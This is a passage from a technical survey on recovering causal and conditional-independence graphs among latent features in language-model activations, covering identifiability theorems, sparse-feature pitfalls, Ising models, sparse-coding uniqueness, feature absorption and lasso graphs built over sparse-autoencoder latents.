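The two measurements of a feature need not be equally sensitive. If one measurement of A responds to A twice as strongly as the other, its covariance with any measurement of B is also twice as large, so the analyst can work out the ratio of their sensitivities. A feature that is uncorrelated with all the others needs three measurements.

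An analyst may not even need to know in advance which measurements reflect the same hidden variable. In *High-Dimensional Inference for Cluster-Based Graphical Models*, Eisenach, Bunea and colleagues (2018) assume that each observed variable equals one hidden variable plus noise. Two observed variables that measure the same hidden variable therefore have the same covariance with every third variable, and the analyst can use this pattern to group them. The grouping is unique if each group has at least two members and the covariance matrix of the hidden variables is invertible. Eisenach and colleagues also prove that grouping errors become negligible in large samples.

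Eisenach and colleagues warn that the graph of the group averages generally differs from the graph of the hidden variables and shouldn't be used in its place. Neuroscientists often estimate graphs from averages when they study brain scans, where they reduce more than 200,000 measured points to a few regions. Averaging leaves some noise in each variable. With two measurements per feature in the chain, each average has a variance of 1.25 instead of 1, and the averages for A and C have a partial correlation of about 0.05, although the features have none. With ten measurements per feature, the partial correlation falls to about 0.015.

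Neurons are poor measurements in this sense because, under superposition, each one carries several features. An analyst could instead train two SAEs on the same layer and treat matching latents as two measurements of one feature. But both SAEs would read the same activations, so interference from overlapping directions would affect both measurements similarly. If the two measurements of each feature in the example shared half of their noise, their covariance would be 1.25. The estimated graph would then contain the same false edge as the graph of the averages.

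Psychologists have a similar problem. Epskamp and colleagues mention a health questionnaire that asks whether a person can walk more than a kilometre and whether they can walk a few hundred metres. Anyone who can do the first can do the second, so the answers remain dependent even when the hidden trait is held fixed. Epskamp and colleagues' second extension of the model allows only some of the possible edges among the noise terms, because a complete set would explain the data without any hidden variables.

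### Discrete features with different sets of neighbours

If each feature can take only a few values, the activations form clusters, one for each combination of values. The clusters contain information that the covariance matrix lacks. *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2021) shows how to recover the hidden variables and their joint distribution from such clusters.

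Take three features A, B and C that are each either on or off. Neuron 1 responds to A and B, neuron 2 to A and C, and neuron 3 to B and C.

1. Each neuron has four clusters, for the four states of its two features. Neurons 1 and 2 together have eight. If they had no feature in common, they would have 4 × 4 = 16, so they must share one two-valued feature. Comparisons of this kind reveal which features affect which neurons.
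2. A affects neurons 1 and 2 only. If two of the eight clusters look the same on neuron 3, they must therefore differ only in A. The analyst pairs up the clusters in this way for each feature, which assigns every cluster to a combination of feature values.
3. The share of the data in each cluster is the probability of that combination. The eight shares form the joint distribution of A, B and C, and the analyst can test it for conditional independence with standard methods.

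The second step relies on what Kivva and colleagues call the subset condition, which says that the neurons one feature affects must not all be among those another feature affects. Suppose B affected only neuron 1, and A affected neurons 1 and 2. Two clusters that look the same on neuron 3 could then differ in A, in B or in both. The condition is weaker than the usual requirement in topic modelling that each topic have a word of its own. The original example would not meet that requirement, because no neuron in it is affected by only one feature.

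Kivva and colleagues tested the method on 600 simulated datasets of 10,000 or 15,000 samples, using K-means for clustering. The true graphs had 3 to 25 edges, counting the links to the observed variables. The method got an average of 0 to 1.33 edges wrong, depending on problem size, and six wrong in its worst run. These are good results, but the problems were small and the simulated clusters were tight.

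Language models violate the assumptions in several ways. A feature direction usually has nonzero entries at nearly every neuron, so all the features affect the same set of neurons. Kivva and colleagues prove that the links cannot be recovered when two features affect identical sets. The theorem also requires every combination of feature values to have a positive probability, but "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever" form a hierarchy in which only four of the eight combinations are possible. The number of clusters doubles with each added feature, reaching about a million at twenty features. An active feature in a real network can also vary in strength, which blurs the clusters.

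### Interventions on one feature at a time

An analyst may have data from several contexts in which the features behave differently while W stays the same. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where each context changes a single feature. Each feature is a linear function of the features that influence it, plus independent noise, and the influences form no cycles. A perfect intervention on a feature removes all influences on it but still lets it vary, while a soft intervention only changes those influences.

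Their opening example shows how mixing can hide a link. Feature 2 influences feature 1, with z₁ = −z₂ + ε₁ and z₂ = ε₂, where both noise terms have variance 1. The directions are (−2, 2) for feature 1 and (2, −1) for feature 2. In a second context, the variance of ε₂ is 1/4.

Whenever z₂ rises by 1, it adds its own direction to the activations and also lowers z₁ by 1. The total change is (2, −1) − (−2, 2) = (4, −3). Two independent features with directions (−2, 2) and (4, −3) therefore produce the same activations in both contexts, and the second context gives no evidence of the link. To find it, the analyst also has to intervene on feature 1. These are the precision matrices of the activations in the two contexts and in a third, where a perfect intervention cuts the link:

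```
Ordinary data        Variance of z₂ changed        Link to z₁ cut

3.25    4                 6.25    7                  1.25   1.5
  4     5                   7     8                   1.5    2
```

Subtracting the first matrix from the second gives a matrix with 3 in every entry. This has rank 1 and is a multiple of the product of (1, 1) with itself, which means that z₂ can be read from the activations as x₁ + x₂. Subtracting the first matrix from the third gives

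```
 −2    −2.5
−2.5    −3
```

which has rank 2. If the two features were independent, an intervention on feature 1 could only change its variance, and the difference would have rank 1 again.

Squires and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Changing one feature changes the precision matrix by a matrix of rank 1 if no other feature influences that feature, and of rank 2 otherwise. An analyst can start with the features that give rank 1, remove their contributions from the other differences and look again for differences of rank 1. Repeating this shows which features lie upstream of which.

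One perfect intervention on each of the d features, plus data with no intervention, is enough to recover the whole graph. In the worst case, all d interventions are necessary. Soft interventions on all d features recover only the ancestors of each feature, without showing which of those ancestors affect it directly.

For example, feature 3 might influence feature 2, which influences feature 1. If we add c times feature 3 to feature 1 and subtract c times direction 1 from direction 3, the activations stay the same, but feature 3 now influences feature 1 directly. A soft intervention that changes the effect of feature 2 on feature 1 also produces the same activations in both versions. The conditional-independence graph is a chain in the original version and a triangle in the altered one, so even with data from this intervention, the graph may remain undetermined. A perfect intervention on feature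 1 distinguishes the two versions, because it makes the original feature 1 independent of feature 3, while the altered feature 1 still contains c times feature 3.

This approach needs only covariance matrices, so the features can be Gaussian. Suitable contexts are hard to find, however. Squires and colleagues suggest cells exposed to different small molecules, provided that each molecule disrupts only one mechanism, and they apply the method to gene-expression data. In language, changing the context rarely affects only one mechanism. Translating a text from English to French, for example, changes the features for individual words and spelling, and probably also which topics are likely.

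An analyst can intervene on a network by adding a feature direction to its activations. But this requires knowing the direction, which is part of what the analyst is trying to find. Adding it at the layer under study also leaves the other features at that layer unchanged, because the network has already computed them. To affect them, the intervention would have to come earlier in the computation and still directly change only one feature.

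### Many distributions and the sparsest graph

Contexts can also help when they change many features at once. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) allow any changes in how the features depend on each other, as long as there are enough different changes. The features can have nonlinear relationships, and the activations can be any smooth, invertible function of them. Among all models that fit the distribution in every context, the analyst chooses the one whose conditional-independence graph has the fewest edges.

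The linear Gaussian case shows why this works. Suppose an analyst's features ẑ are mixtures of the true ones, so that z = Rẑ for some invertible matrix R. If the true features have precision matrix Θ, the analyst's features have precision matrix RᵀΘR. Its entry for features k and l is

Σᵢ RᵢₖRᵢₗΘᵢᵢ + Σ (RᵢₖRⱼₗ + RⱼₖRᵢₗ)Θᵢⱼ,

where the second sum runs over the edges of the true graph. With a single Θ, the terms can cancel and make a false model look sparse, which is how an earlier section could replace any feature graph with an empty one. If Θ takes many different values while R stays fixed, a cancellation in legal text will generally fail in French text or computer code. With enough variety, the entry is zero in every distribution only if each product RᵢₖRᵢₗ and each sum in brackets is zero. Each missing edge then limits how the features can be mixed.

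For n features whose graph has e edges, the theorem requires 2n + e + 1 sufficiently different distributions. The sparsest model then has the correct graph, up to the labels of the features. However, each recovered feature can still mix one true feature with some of its "intimate neighbours", Zhang and colleagues' term for neighbours that also have an edge to all of the true feature's other neighbours.

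In the chain A – B – C, A's only neighbour is B, so B counts as an intimate neighbour of A. The recovered version of A may therefore be a blend such as A + 0.3B. This doesn't affect the graph, because once B is fixed, adding a multiple of it to A creates no dependence on C. B has two neighbours that share no edge, so the method recovers it without mixing. An analyst could therefore get the graph right but misdescribe a node, for instance by taking a blend of "golden retriever" and "dog" for a single concept.

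A language model can process text from thousands of sources, so analysts can obtain different distributions far more easily than selective interventions. But for a layer with 2,304 features and ten edges per feature, the theorem would require about 16,000 distributions, each with enough data to estimate the dependence among all the features. The theorem also assumes a smooth density that is positive everywhere, which excludes features that are exactly zero on most inputs.

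### The order of tokens

Text has an order, and features at earlier tokens affect features at later ones. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use this order to look for a feature graph in language-model activations. Their model for token t is

x_t = W z_t,
z_t = B₁z_{t−1} + B₂z_{t−2} + … + M z_t + ε_t.

The matrices B₁, B₂ and so on contain the effects of features at earlier tokens. M contains the effects of features on one another at the same token, and these effects form no cycles. The noise terms ε_t are independent across features and tokens, with variance 1, and at most one of them is Gaussian. Given the features at earlier tokens, the features at token t have precision matrix (I − M)ᵀ(I − M), so M determines their conditional-independence graph.

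The covariances between activations at different tokens, together with the non-Gaussian noise, determine ε_t up to order and sign. They don't determine the features. Song and colleagues prove that any other model that fits equally well has

Ŵ = WR,  I − M̂ = P(I − M)R,  B̂ = PBR for each lag,

where P only reorders the noise terms and flips their signs, and R can be any invertible matrix that keeps the diagonal of M̂ at zero. The theorem requires at least as many dimensions as features.

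An earlier version of the paper relied on a more general theorem for nonlinear models. That theorem uses the past where Zhang and colleagues use different distributions. It requires the past to change the dependence among n features with e edges in n + e independent ways. Song and colleagues later showed that in a linear model the past can change it in at most n, because M is the same at every token. The general theorem therefore can't be applied to a linear model that has any same-token edge.

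To remove the ambiguity, they assume that every feature with same-token effects affects at least one feature that no other feature affects. They then choose the sparsest M and argue that any R that mixes features would add nonzero entries to M. If so, the features would be identifiable up to order and scale. In a weaker version, they assume that the features fall into groups with no same-token effects between them, and conclude that mixing can occur only within a group.

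But a sparse M does not rule out mixing. If R = (I − M)⁻¹ and P = I, then M̂ = 0. This model fits the data perfectly and has no same-token edges, so a rule based only on the sparsity of M will always select it over a true model with such edges. The published argument does not account for the 1s on the diagonal of I − M, which the off-diagonal entries of another column can cancel.

The model with M̂ = 0 usually has more edges between tokens, since B̂ = B(I − M)⁻¹. Penalising those edges too can therefore favour the true model. Song and colleagues' three-feature simulation provides an example:

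| | Same-token edges | Entries in B | Sum of absolute values in M and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 2 | 4 | 3.40 |
| Alternative with M̂ = 0 | 0 | 7 | 3.56 |

With equal penalties on M and B, the true model scores slightly better than the alternative. In the simulation, however, the penalty on M was 100,000 times as strong as the penalty on B, which favours the alternative. Song and colleagues report that the fit still recovered both matrices precisely. Something other than the penalty, perhaps the starting values, probably explains this.

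They also ran simulations with up to 1,024 features and 50 million samples. Two earlier methods ran out of memory above 200 features or failed to scale past 16. The linear method's recovered features had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones, but this can't clearly distinguish the right graph from an empty one. In these simulations M was a chain in which each feature received half the value of the one before it. If the other inputs to the features are roughly uncorrelated and have equal variances, the features of the model with M̂ = 0 would correlate with the true ones at about 0.87.

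Song and colleagues also trained the model on real activations, taken from the 160-million-parameter language model Pythia over 50 million tokens, and included effects from up to 20 tokens back. Most of the examples come from a version with 3,072 features. That is more than the layer's 768 dimensions, so the theorem does not cover these results.

Many of the edges between tokens are plausible. In legal texts, a feature for "appeals" leads to one for "affirmed", as when a higher court confirms a decision. Nationality adjectives lead to the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81. Same-token edges are weaker, and the published examples include 0.23 between two features for court citations and 0.02 between a feature for months and one for full dates.

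One test used three kinds of text with an obvious sequence and divided the coefficient for the expected edge by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The baseline was an ordinary SAE followed by a regression of each token's latents on those of earlier tokens.

| Method | Legal | XML | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE and regression | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Song and colleagues | 19.95 | 8.63 | 2.66 |

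The difference is large, but part of it may come from the sparsity penalty, which shrinks most coefficients and so lowers the standard deviation. The description of the regression includes no such penalty. The test also covers only edges between tokens, while the ambiguity is most serious for edges within a token.

The features' inconsistent interpretations are another reason for caution. In the published lists of edges, feature 2592 is interpreted variously as a court's location, "decision", "research", "magazine" and "module". Feature 1856 is interpreted as an error message in one edge and as the volume number of a court case in another. These features seem to combine several concepts, in which case an edge between two of them doesn't link one concept to another. The model scores about as well as ordinary SAEs on standard SAE benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't test edges.

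*Priors in time*, a 2026 conference paper, also builds time into the SAE. It argues that ordinary SAEs don't match the temporal structure of language-model activations. Its Temporal SAE splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a residual with new information. In its experiments, this helped separate slow-changing from fast-changing information and find the boundaries between events. The split resembles the division between earlier tokens and noise in Song and colleagues' model, and it could help an analyst remove dependence that comes from earlier tokens. However, recovering the same-token graph would still require an assumption that fixes R.

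### How many features the theorems allow

Most of these theorems hold only for at most one feature per dimension. The table shows their limits for a layer with 2,304 dimensions, the size of the Gemma 2 2B layer discussed earlier.

| Source of information | Maximum number of features | Main additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurements | 1,152 | each neuron measures only one feature |
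| Clusters of discrete values | no fixed limit (2,304 for the fast algorithm) | every combination of values occurs |
| Single-feature interventions | 2,304 | one perfect intervention per feature |
| Many distributions | 2,304 | about 16,000 distributions at ten edges per feature |
| Order of tokens | 2,304 | an assumption that rules out mixing |

SAEs for this layer have 32 times as many features as the usual limit allows. The limit exists because the proofs rely on inverting the mixing to calculate the features' values from the activations. This inverse doesn't exist when there are more features than dimensions, as in the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart.

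The theorem for discrete features is an exception because it identifies features by the neurons they affect. For example, four neurons could in principle carry six identifiable features, each affecting a different pair of neurons, because no pair contains another. The fast version of the algorithm cannot handle more features than neurons, because it needs the patterns of affected neurons to be linearly independent.

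An analyst could try to stay within the limit by using a narrow set of texts. In a collection of French recipes, "the text is in French" is always active, and features for programming languages rarely are. The number of features that vary might then fall below the number of dimensions. But selecting texts is a form of conditioning, so it can create dependence between features, just as looking only at texts that mention brioche can. The resulting graph would describe the features within that collection and might not hold elsewhere.

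Another option is to separate the features with an SAE first and then study a subset of its latents. Song and colleagues tried this with a ready-made SAE for Gemma 2 2B, fitting their time model to the 2,034 most frequently active of its roughly 16,000 latents. They found plausible edges, such as one from function definitions to variable definitions. The theorem assumes that the included features account for all of the activations, so it doesn't apply here, even though the subset has fewer latents than the activations have dimensions. The roughly 14,000 excluded latents become hidden variables and can add edges among the included ones.

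## Why sparse features break the Gaussian rule

Many of the results so far assume that features are Gaussian. A feature such as "the text is in French" is zero on most inputs and positive on the rest, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. For features like this, a zero in the precision matrix shows only that two features have no linear relation once the linear effects of the others are removed. The two may still be conditionally dependent, and features that are conditionally independent can have a nonzero entry.

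### Two examples with known features

Feature B is how strongly a text is about cooking. It is 0 on 80% of inputs, 1 on 10% and 3 on the remaining 10%. Feature A is "mentions an oven" and feature C is "mentions a knife". When B > 0, A and C are each active with probability 0.5, independently of each other. Otherwise both are inactive. The true graph is the chain A – B – C.

1. A and C have a covariance of 0.04, and each has a covariance of 0.16 with B. The variance of B is 0.84, and A and C each have variance 0.09.
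2. Linear regression on B accounts for 0.16²/0.84, or about 0.0305, of the covariance between A and C. About 0.0095 remains.
3. The residual variance of A and of C is 0.09 − 0.0305 = 0.0595, so their partial correlation is 0.0095/0.0595 = 0.16.

The precision matrix therefore has a false edge between A and C, even though the analyst has the exact values of every feature and unlimited data. The edge appears because the probability of A is not a linear function of B's strength. It is 0, 0.5 and 0.5 at the three strengths of B.

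The precision matrix can just as easily miss a real dependence. Suppose a feature D is active on 15% of the inputs where B is 0, on 80% of those where B is 1, and never where B is 3. The covariance of B and D is then exactly zero, because D's high rate when B is 1 is offset by its absence when B is 3. The precision matrix for the pair therefore has no edge, even though D depends strongly on B.

A standard extension of the Gaussian rule covers variables that are strictly increasing functions of Gaussian ones. It doesn't cover sparse features, because such a function of a continuous variable cannot be exactly zero on 80% of inputs.

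### Binary features and the Ising model

The problem is more tractable if we keep only whether each feature is active. The Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, is the standard model of pairwise dependence among binary variables. With xᵢ = 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one, it sets

p(x) ∝ exp(Σ θᵢxᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ),

where the second sum runs over pairs. The bias θᵢ controls how often feature i is active, and θᵢⱼ is the coupling between i and j. If we hold all the other variables fixed, the log-odds that feature i is active are θᵢ + Σⱼ θᵢⱼxⱼ. Switching feature j on changes them by θᵢⱼ, so a zero coupling means that i and j are independent given the rest, and a nonzero coupling means that they are not. An analyst can estimate the couplings by logistic regression of each variable on all the others. Bhalla and colleagues fit a model of this kind to SAE latents.

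A zero coupling means that two variables are conditionally independent given the rest, as a zero precision entry does for Gaussian variables, but couplings and precision entries are different numbers. In *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, Loh and Wainwright work out when both are zero for the same pairs of variables. If the variables are binary and their graph is a tree (a graph with no cycles), the inverse covariance matrix is zero for exactly the pairs with no edge between them.

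In a chain where x₁ and x₃ are connected only through a binary feature x₂, the expected value of x₁ given x₂ takes just two values, so a straight line can fit it exactly. Linear regression on x₂ therefore removes all the dependence that runs through x₂. In the cooking example, B had three values, and linear regression left some of the dependence in place.

The Gaussian rule can fail on cycles even when every variable is binary. In the cycle 1 – 2 – 3 – 4 – 1, variables 1 and 3 together separate 2 from 4. The expected value of x₂ can differ for each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₃, and a linear formula a + bx₁ + cx₃ generally can't match all four. When Loh and Wainwright give every variable a bias of 0.1 and every edge a coupling of 2, the inverse covariance matrix of a four-variable chain has a zero for every pair not joined by an edge, but the matrix for the cycle has no zeros.

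The false entries are small, though. In the cycle, the partial correlation is 0.10 for the true edges and 0.003 for the two missing ones. With a bias of −3, each feature is active on about 10% of inputs, and the values are 0.27 and 0.012. A modest cut-off would delete the false edges in either case, but it might keep the one in the cooking example. The coupling is 2 in both versions of the cycle, yet the partial correlation of a true edge almost triples because the features are active on 10% of inputs rather than 98%. Ranking edges by partial correlation therefore mixes up how strongly features are linked with how often they are active.

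### Repairing the matrix with products

Loh and Wainwright fix the four-variable cycle example by adding the product x₁x₃ as a fifth variable. Any function of the binary variables x₁ and x₃ is a linear combination of a constant, x₁, x₃ and x₁x₃, so the regression can now match all four expected values. In the inverse covariance matrix of all five variables, the entry for x₂ and x₄ is zero. The entry for x₁ and x₃ is still nonzero, although they share no edge.

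The general theorem works in the same way.

1. Add edges to the graph until every cycle of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. This is called a triangulation.
2. For every group of variables that are all joined to one another in the enlarged graph, add the product of the group's members to the data.
3. The inverse covariance matrix of this longer list has a zero for every two entries that don't fit together inside one such group.

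A variable with more than two values is replaced by a separate indicator for each nonzero value. In the cooking example, separate indicators for B = 1 and B = 3 would remove the false edge.

Fewer products are usually enough, because only the sets of variables that separate one group from the next need them. If each of these sets contains a single variable, the ordinary covariance matrix works without any added products. Trees satisfy this condition, and so do graphs made of fully joined groups that meet at single variables. For such graphs, Loh and Wainwright prove that the graphical lasso recovers the edges of an Ising model using on the order of d² log p samples, where p is the number of variables and d is the largest number of neighbours, under conditions similar to those for Gaussian data. For other graphs, the graphical lasso generally converges to the wrong answer.

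Choosing the products requires already knowing the graph, but Loh and Wainwright also offer a version that requires only an upper limit d on the number of neighbours. It regresses each variable on all products of up to d other variables. With 73,728 SAE latents, that is about 2.7 billion products per regression for d = 2 and more than 10²⁶ for d = 6. Logistic regression takes far less computation, but it assumes an Ising model, in which variables interact only in pairs.

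### Hidden binary variables create interactions among three or more

Even if all the features together follow an Ising model, the recorded ones generally don't once some are hidden. The algebra is simplest if we write each feature as s = +1 when active and −1 when inactive. Suppose a hidden hub h, also ±1, adds h(b + Σ wᵢsᵢ) to the log-probability, where b is its bias and wᵢ its coupling to neighbour i. Summing the probability over h = +1 and h = −1 leaves the term

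log 2cosh(b + Σ wᵢsᵢ)

in the log-probability of the recorded variables. For Gaussian variables, the corresponding term was a sum over pairs. This one contains products of three or more variables as well.

To see them, take a hub with three neighbours and b = w = 1. The term depends only on how many neighbours are active:

| Active neighbours | Combinations | b + Σ wᵢsᵢ | log 2cosh |
|---|---|---|---|
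| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4.000 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.018 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 2.018 |

Any function of ±1 variables can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of a constant, the single variables, their pairwise products and so on. The coefficient of each product is the average of the function times that product over all combinations of the variables' values.

- **Pairwise, s₁s₂:** (4.000 − 2.018 − 0.693 + 2.018)/8 = 0.41.
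- **Three-way, s₁s₂s₃:** (4.000 − 3 × 2.018 + 3 × 0.693 − 2.018)/8 = −0.25.

The coupling between the first two neighbours is therefore 0.41 − 0.25s₃, which is 0.16 when the third neighbour is active and 0.66 when it is not. Activating the first neighbour multiplies the odds that the second is active by about 1.9 in the first case and by 14 in the second. When the third neighbour is active, the hub is very probably active too, so the first neighbour adds little information about the hub.

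Hiding the hub joins its three neighbours in a triangle, by the same rule as before. But one number per edge is no longer enough to describe the result, so a pairwise model is misspecified however much data the analyst has. The Ising model that best fits these three variables has a coupling of 0.36 for each pair and predicts that exactly one neighbour will be active on 10.3% of inputs, while the true figure is 6.6%.

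In the Gaussian case, a direct link can exactly offset the fill-in and remove the edge. But here, a direct coupling of −0.41 between the first two neighbours would cancel their pairwise term and leave the three-way term. They would still share an edge, because their coupling would be −0.25 when the third neighbour is active and +0.25 when it is inactive. How the interaction divides into pairwise and three-way terms also depends on the coding. With 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, the same hub has a pairwise term of 2.65 and a three-way term of −1.99.

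A restricted Boltzmann machine has a recorded layer and a hidden layer, with links only between the two. Di Sarra and Roudi (2026) compare several kinds of hidden variable in these models in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. If the hidden variables are Gaussian and the recorded ones are binary, marginalising over the hidden variables creates only pairwise terms. *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2019) points out that the matrix of these terms has a rank no higher than the number of hidden variables. This matrix is much like the low-rank correction L in the Gaussian case. Binary hidden variables and non-negative ones create interactions of every order.

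When the couplings are weak, the interaction among n recorded variables is roughly the product of their couplings to the hidden variable times the hidden variable's n-th cumulant. Cumulants describe the shape of a distribution. The second is the variance, the third measures skew, and for a Gaussian all cumulants from the third onwards are zero. A hidden hub with b = 0 is active half the time and has no skew, so it creates no three-way terms, but rare features are heavily skewed and do create them.

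Higher-order terms are often weaker than pairwise ones. Di Sarra and Roudi generated 500 machines with random weights at each of several weight strengths. Each machine had five recorded variables and 500 hidden ones. When the hidden variables were binary or non-negative, interactions usually got weaker as their order rose, even when the weights were large. A pairwise model may therefore be a fair approximation when many hidden variables each have a small effect. The approximation is less safe when there is a single strong parent, as in the example above, where the three-way term is 60% as large as the pairwise one.

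### How sparsity reveals the feature directions

The same departure from Gaussianity helps identify the feature directions, which covariance cannot do. Suppose two independent features have equal variance and perpendicular directions, and each is active on 10% of inputs. The activations then have the same variance in every direction, so their covariance doesn't reveal the two feature directions. But 81% of inputs activate neither feature, 18% exactly one, and 1% both. About 95% of the inputs that activate at least one feature therefore produce activations exactly on one of two lines, which run along the feature directions. Gaussian features with the same covariance would instead produce a round cloud.

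Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of information to find directions along which the data are as independent as possible. In the classical case, with as many dimensions as features and no noise, it determines the features' directions up to order and scale if the features are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Some versions allow more features than dimensions, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that these typically rely on independence too. ICA is therefore poorly suited to building a feature graph, since the graph of independent features has no edges. If the true features depend on each other, the most independent directions may not be the true ones.

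Sparse coding replaces independence with assumptions about which features are active together. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider d features of which at most k are active on any input, and prove that two conditions are enough to determine the directions and the feature values up to order and scale:

- No two different sets of feature values with at most k active features produce the same activations. Almost any choice of directions satisfies this if there are at least 2k dimensions.
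- Every possible combination of k features appears in the data, with at least k + 1 randomly drawn samples of each.

The first condition allows far more features than dimensions, unlike most of the theorems in the previous section. Without noise, six dimensions could be enough for 1,000 features with three active at a time. The second condition is much harder to meet, since those 1,000 features can form 166 million combinations of three.

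*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that far fewer combinations can suffice, and that small amounts of noise cause only proportionally small errors in the directions. The main requirement is that **the combinations containing a given feature have no other feature in common**. For the same 1,000 features, 1,000 well-chosen combinations meet this requirement, although the proof then requires more than 300 million samples of each combination. The learned dictionary must also have at least as many directions as there are features. If it has 1,100 directions instead of 1,000, the theorem still guarantees that at least 800 of the true directions are among them.

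Neither theorem requires independence. Two features can be strongly correlated as long as the necessary combinations occur, so in principle one can use sparse coding to find the directions first and then measure the dependence between features. Klindt and colleagues base their case for interpreting networks on this kind of result. They argue that training leads a network to represent the true features up to a linear map, and that sparse coding can then separate them. Shi and colleagues caution that such a theorem applies to a network only if the network's activations meet the theorem's assumptions, or if a further result covers the violations. Finding a latent with a recognisable meaning is not evidence that the activations meet those assumptions.

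### Why hierarchies remain a problem

A hierarchy violates Garfinkle and Hillar's requirement because every combination of active features that includes "golden retriever" also includes "dog". Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so violating it doesn't by itself prove that recovery fails, but a small example does.

Let "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length one, and let each have strength 1 when active. A text about a golden retriever then produces w₁ + w₂. A dictionary could replace w₂ with the combined direction (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and represent this text with one active latent of strength 1.41 instead of two of strength 1. This lowers the SAE's penalty on the text from 2 to 1.41, while the reconstruction stays perfect and other dogs are represented as before. Training therefore favours the incorrect dictionary, in which the "dog" latent is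 inactive on golden retrievers. Researchers call this feature absorption. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly attributes absorption to the overlap between general and specialised features, and finds that recovery can fail when features are not sparse enough.

Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a hierarchical pair, meaning a parent feature and its child. The proof uses a condition that every local optimum of the standard objective must satisfy, whatever process generated the data.

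1. Subtract the mean from the child's values and divide by the size of the lowest result, so that an inactive child has the value −1.
2. Collect the values the child takes while the parent is inactive. At an optimum, minus the cosine between the two directions must lie within the range of these values.
3. The child is always inactive when the parent is, so the only value is −1. The cosine must be 1, which means that the two directions are identical.

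For two independent features that are each active less than half the time, the range in step 2 covers −1 to 1, so any angle is allowed. Correlated features can also pass if each still takes its full range of values while the other is off. Mutually exclusive categories pass if each is active on at most half of the inputs, which explains why dictionaries tend to turn hierarchies into sets of exclusive features.

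Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used for training. The same SAE did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, mostly through pairs in which one latent was active only when another was. The lack of violations on familiar text is little evidence that GPT-2 lacks such hierarchies, since the training objective would remove them from the dictionary even if the network had them.

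A larger dictionary does not solve the problem. Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, the objective has an optimal solution in which each data point activates at most one latent of its own. The latents are then mutually exclusive, regardless of how the true features depend on each other.

Training can also fail to find directions that the data do determine. On artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave a sparse-coding algorithm the true directions, and it recovered the features almost perfectly, even in new combinations. When they instead gave it the directions an SAE had learned, it did little better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of those directions were substantially wrong.

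## Feature graphs estimated from sparse autoencoders

Researchers have built several graphs over the latents of SAEs trained on real language models. Because nobody knows the true features of these models, researchers can't check the graphs edge by edge and rely instead on indirect controls, such as shuffled data, artificial benchmarks and interventions on the network. They also define edges in very different ways, so a control that supports one kind of edge may be irrelevant to another.

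### Regressing each latent on the others

The nodewise-lasso graph for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, mentioned in the first section, comes closest to a conditional-independence graph. An edge means that each of two latents helps to predict the other in a linear regression that also includes other latents. The SAE reads layer 10, and about 134 of its 131,000 latents are active on a typical token of web text. The procedure works as follows:

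1. Correlate the latents, discard correlations that could easily be chance, and keep the strongest candidates for each latent.
2. Regress each latent on its candidates with the lasso penalty. Keep an edge only if the regressions for both latents select it.
3. Repeat this on 30 random samples of text.
4. For each sample, run the same procedure after shuffling every latent's values separately. Shuffling destroys all dependence between latents, so any edge that still appears is a false alarm.

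| Minimum number of samples with the edge | Edges in the real data | Edges expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| 30 | 302 | 0 |

Edges that appear only once are mostly noise, so the graph keeps only those that appear at least twice. At this cut-off, shuffling accounts for about 3.5% of the edges. The resulting graph is sparse, with fewer than one neighbour per latent on average.

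The author examined by hand only the 302 edges found in all 30 samples, which connect 227 latents. Of these latents, 98 form one large component, and most of the smallest components consist of near-duplicate latents with similar directions. Some other components are easy to interpret, such as one with nine latents for possessive pronouns and one with five for "has been" and the words that follow it. The large component divides into less coherent communities, including some that mix legal language, code and technical jargon.

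The author calls the work a proof of concept. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* proves that the nodewise lasso is consistent under a multivariate normal distribution, so the proof doesn't cover the non-Gaussian latents used here. The author also warns that stability across samples from one dataset doesn't show that the latents are faithful to the network's features, and that several settings need more systematic tuning.

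The author describes the output as a refinement of the correlation graph because candidate neighbours are first screened by correlation. This screening also rules out some true edges. Two independent causes of a common effect, like French and baking in the brioche example, are uncorrelated, so neither becomes a candidate neighbour of the other.

### What shuffling cannot rule out

Shuffling removes all dependence between latents, including any that comes only from an unrecorded variable. It therefore tests whether the edges could have appeared among independent latents, but not whether an unrecorded variable alone could have produced them.

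In the earlier example of a hidden hub with three leaves, each pair of leaves has a partial correlation of 1/3 but no direct link. With 200 samples, the standard error is about 0.07, so the false edge between two leaves is almost five standard errors from zero. It would appear in nearly every resample of the real data and almost never in the shuffled data. A direct link with a partial correlation of 0.1 would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero and would often be missed. Ranking edges by stability would therefore put the false edge above the true one.

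The estimated false discovery rate of 3.5% thus covers only edges that arise by chance, and the share of fill-in among the remaining edges is unknown. Many of the 302 most stable edges could be fill-in, since fill-in is strongest in small groups with a missing parent.

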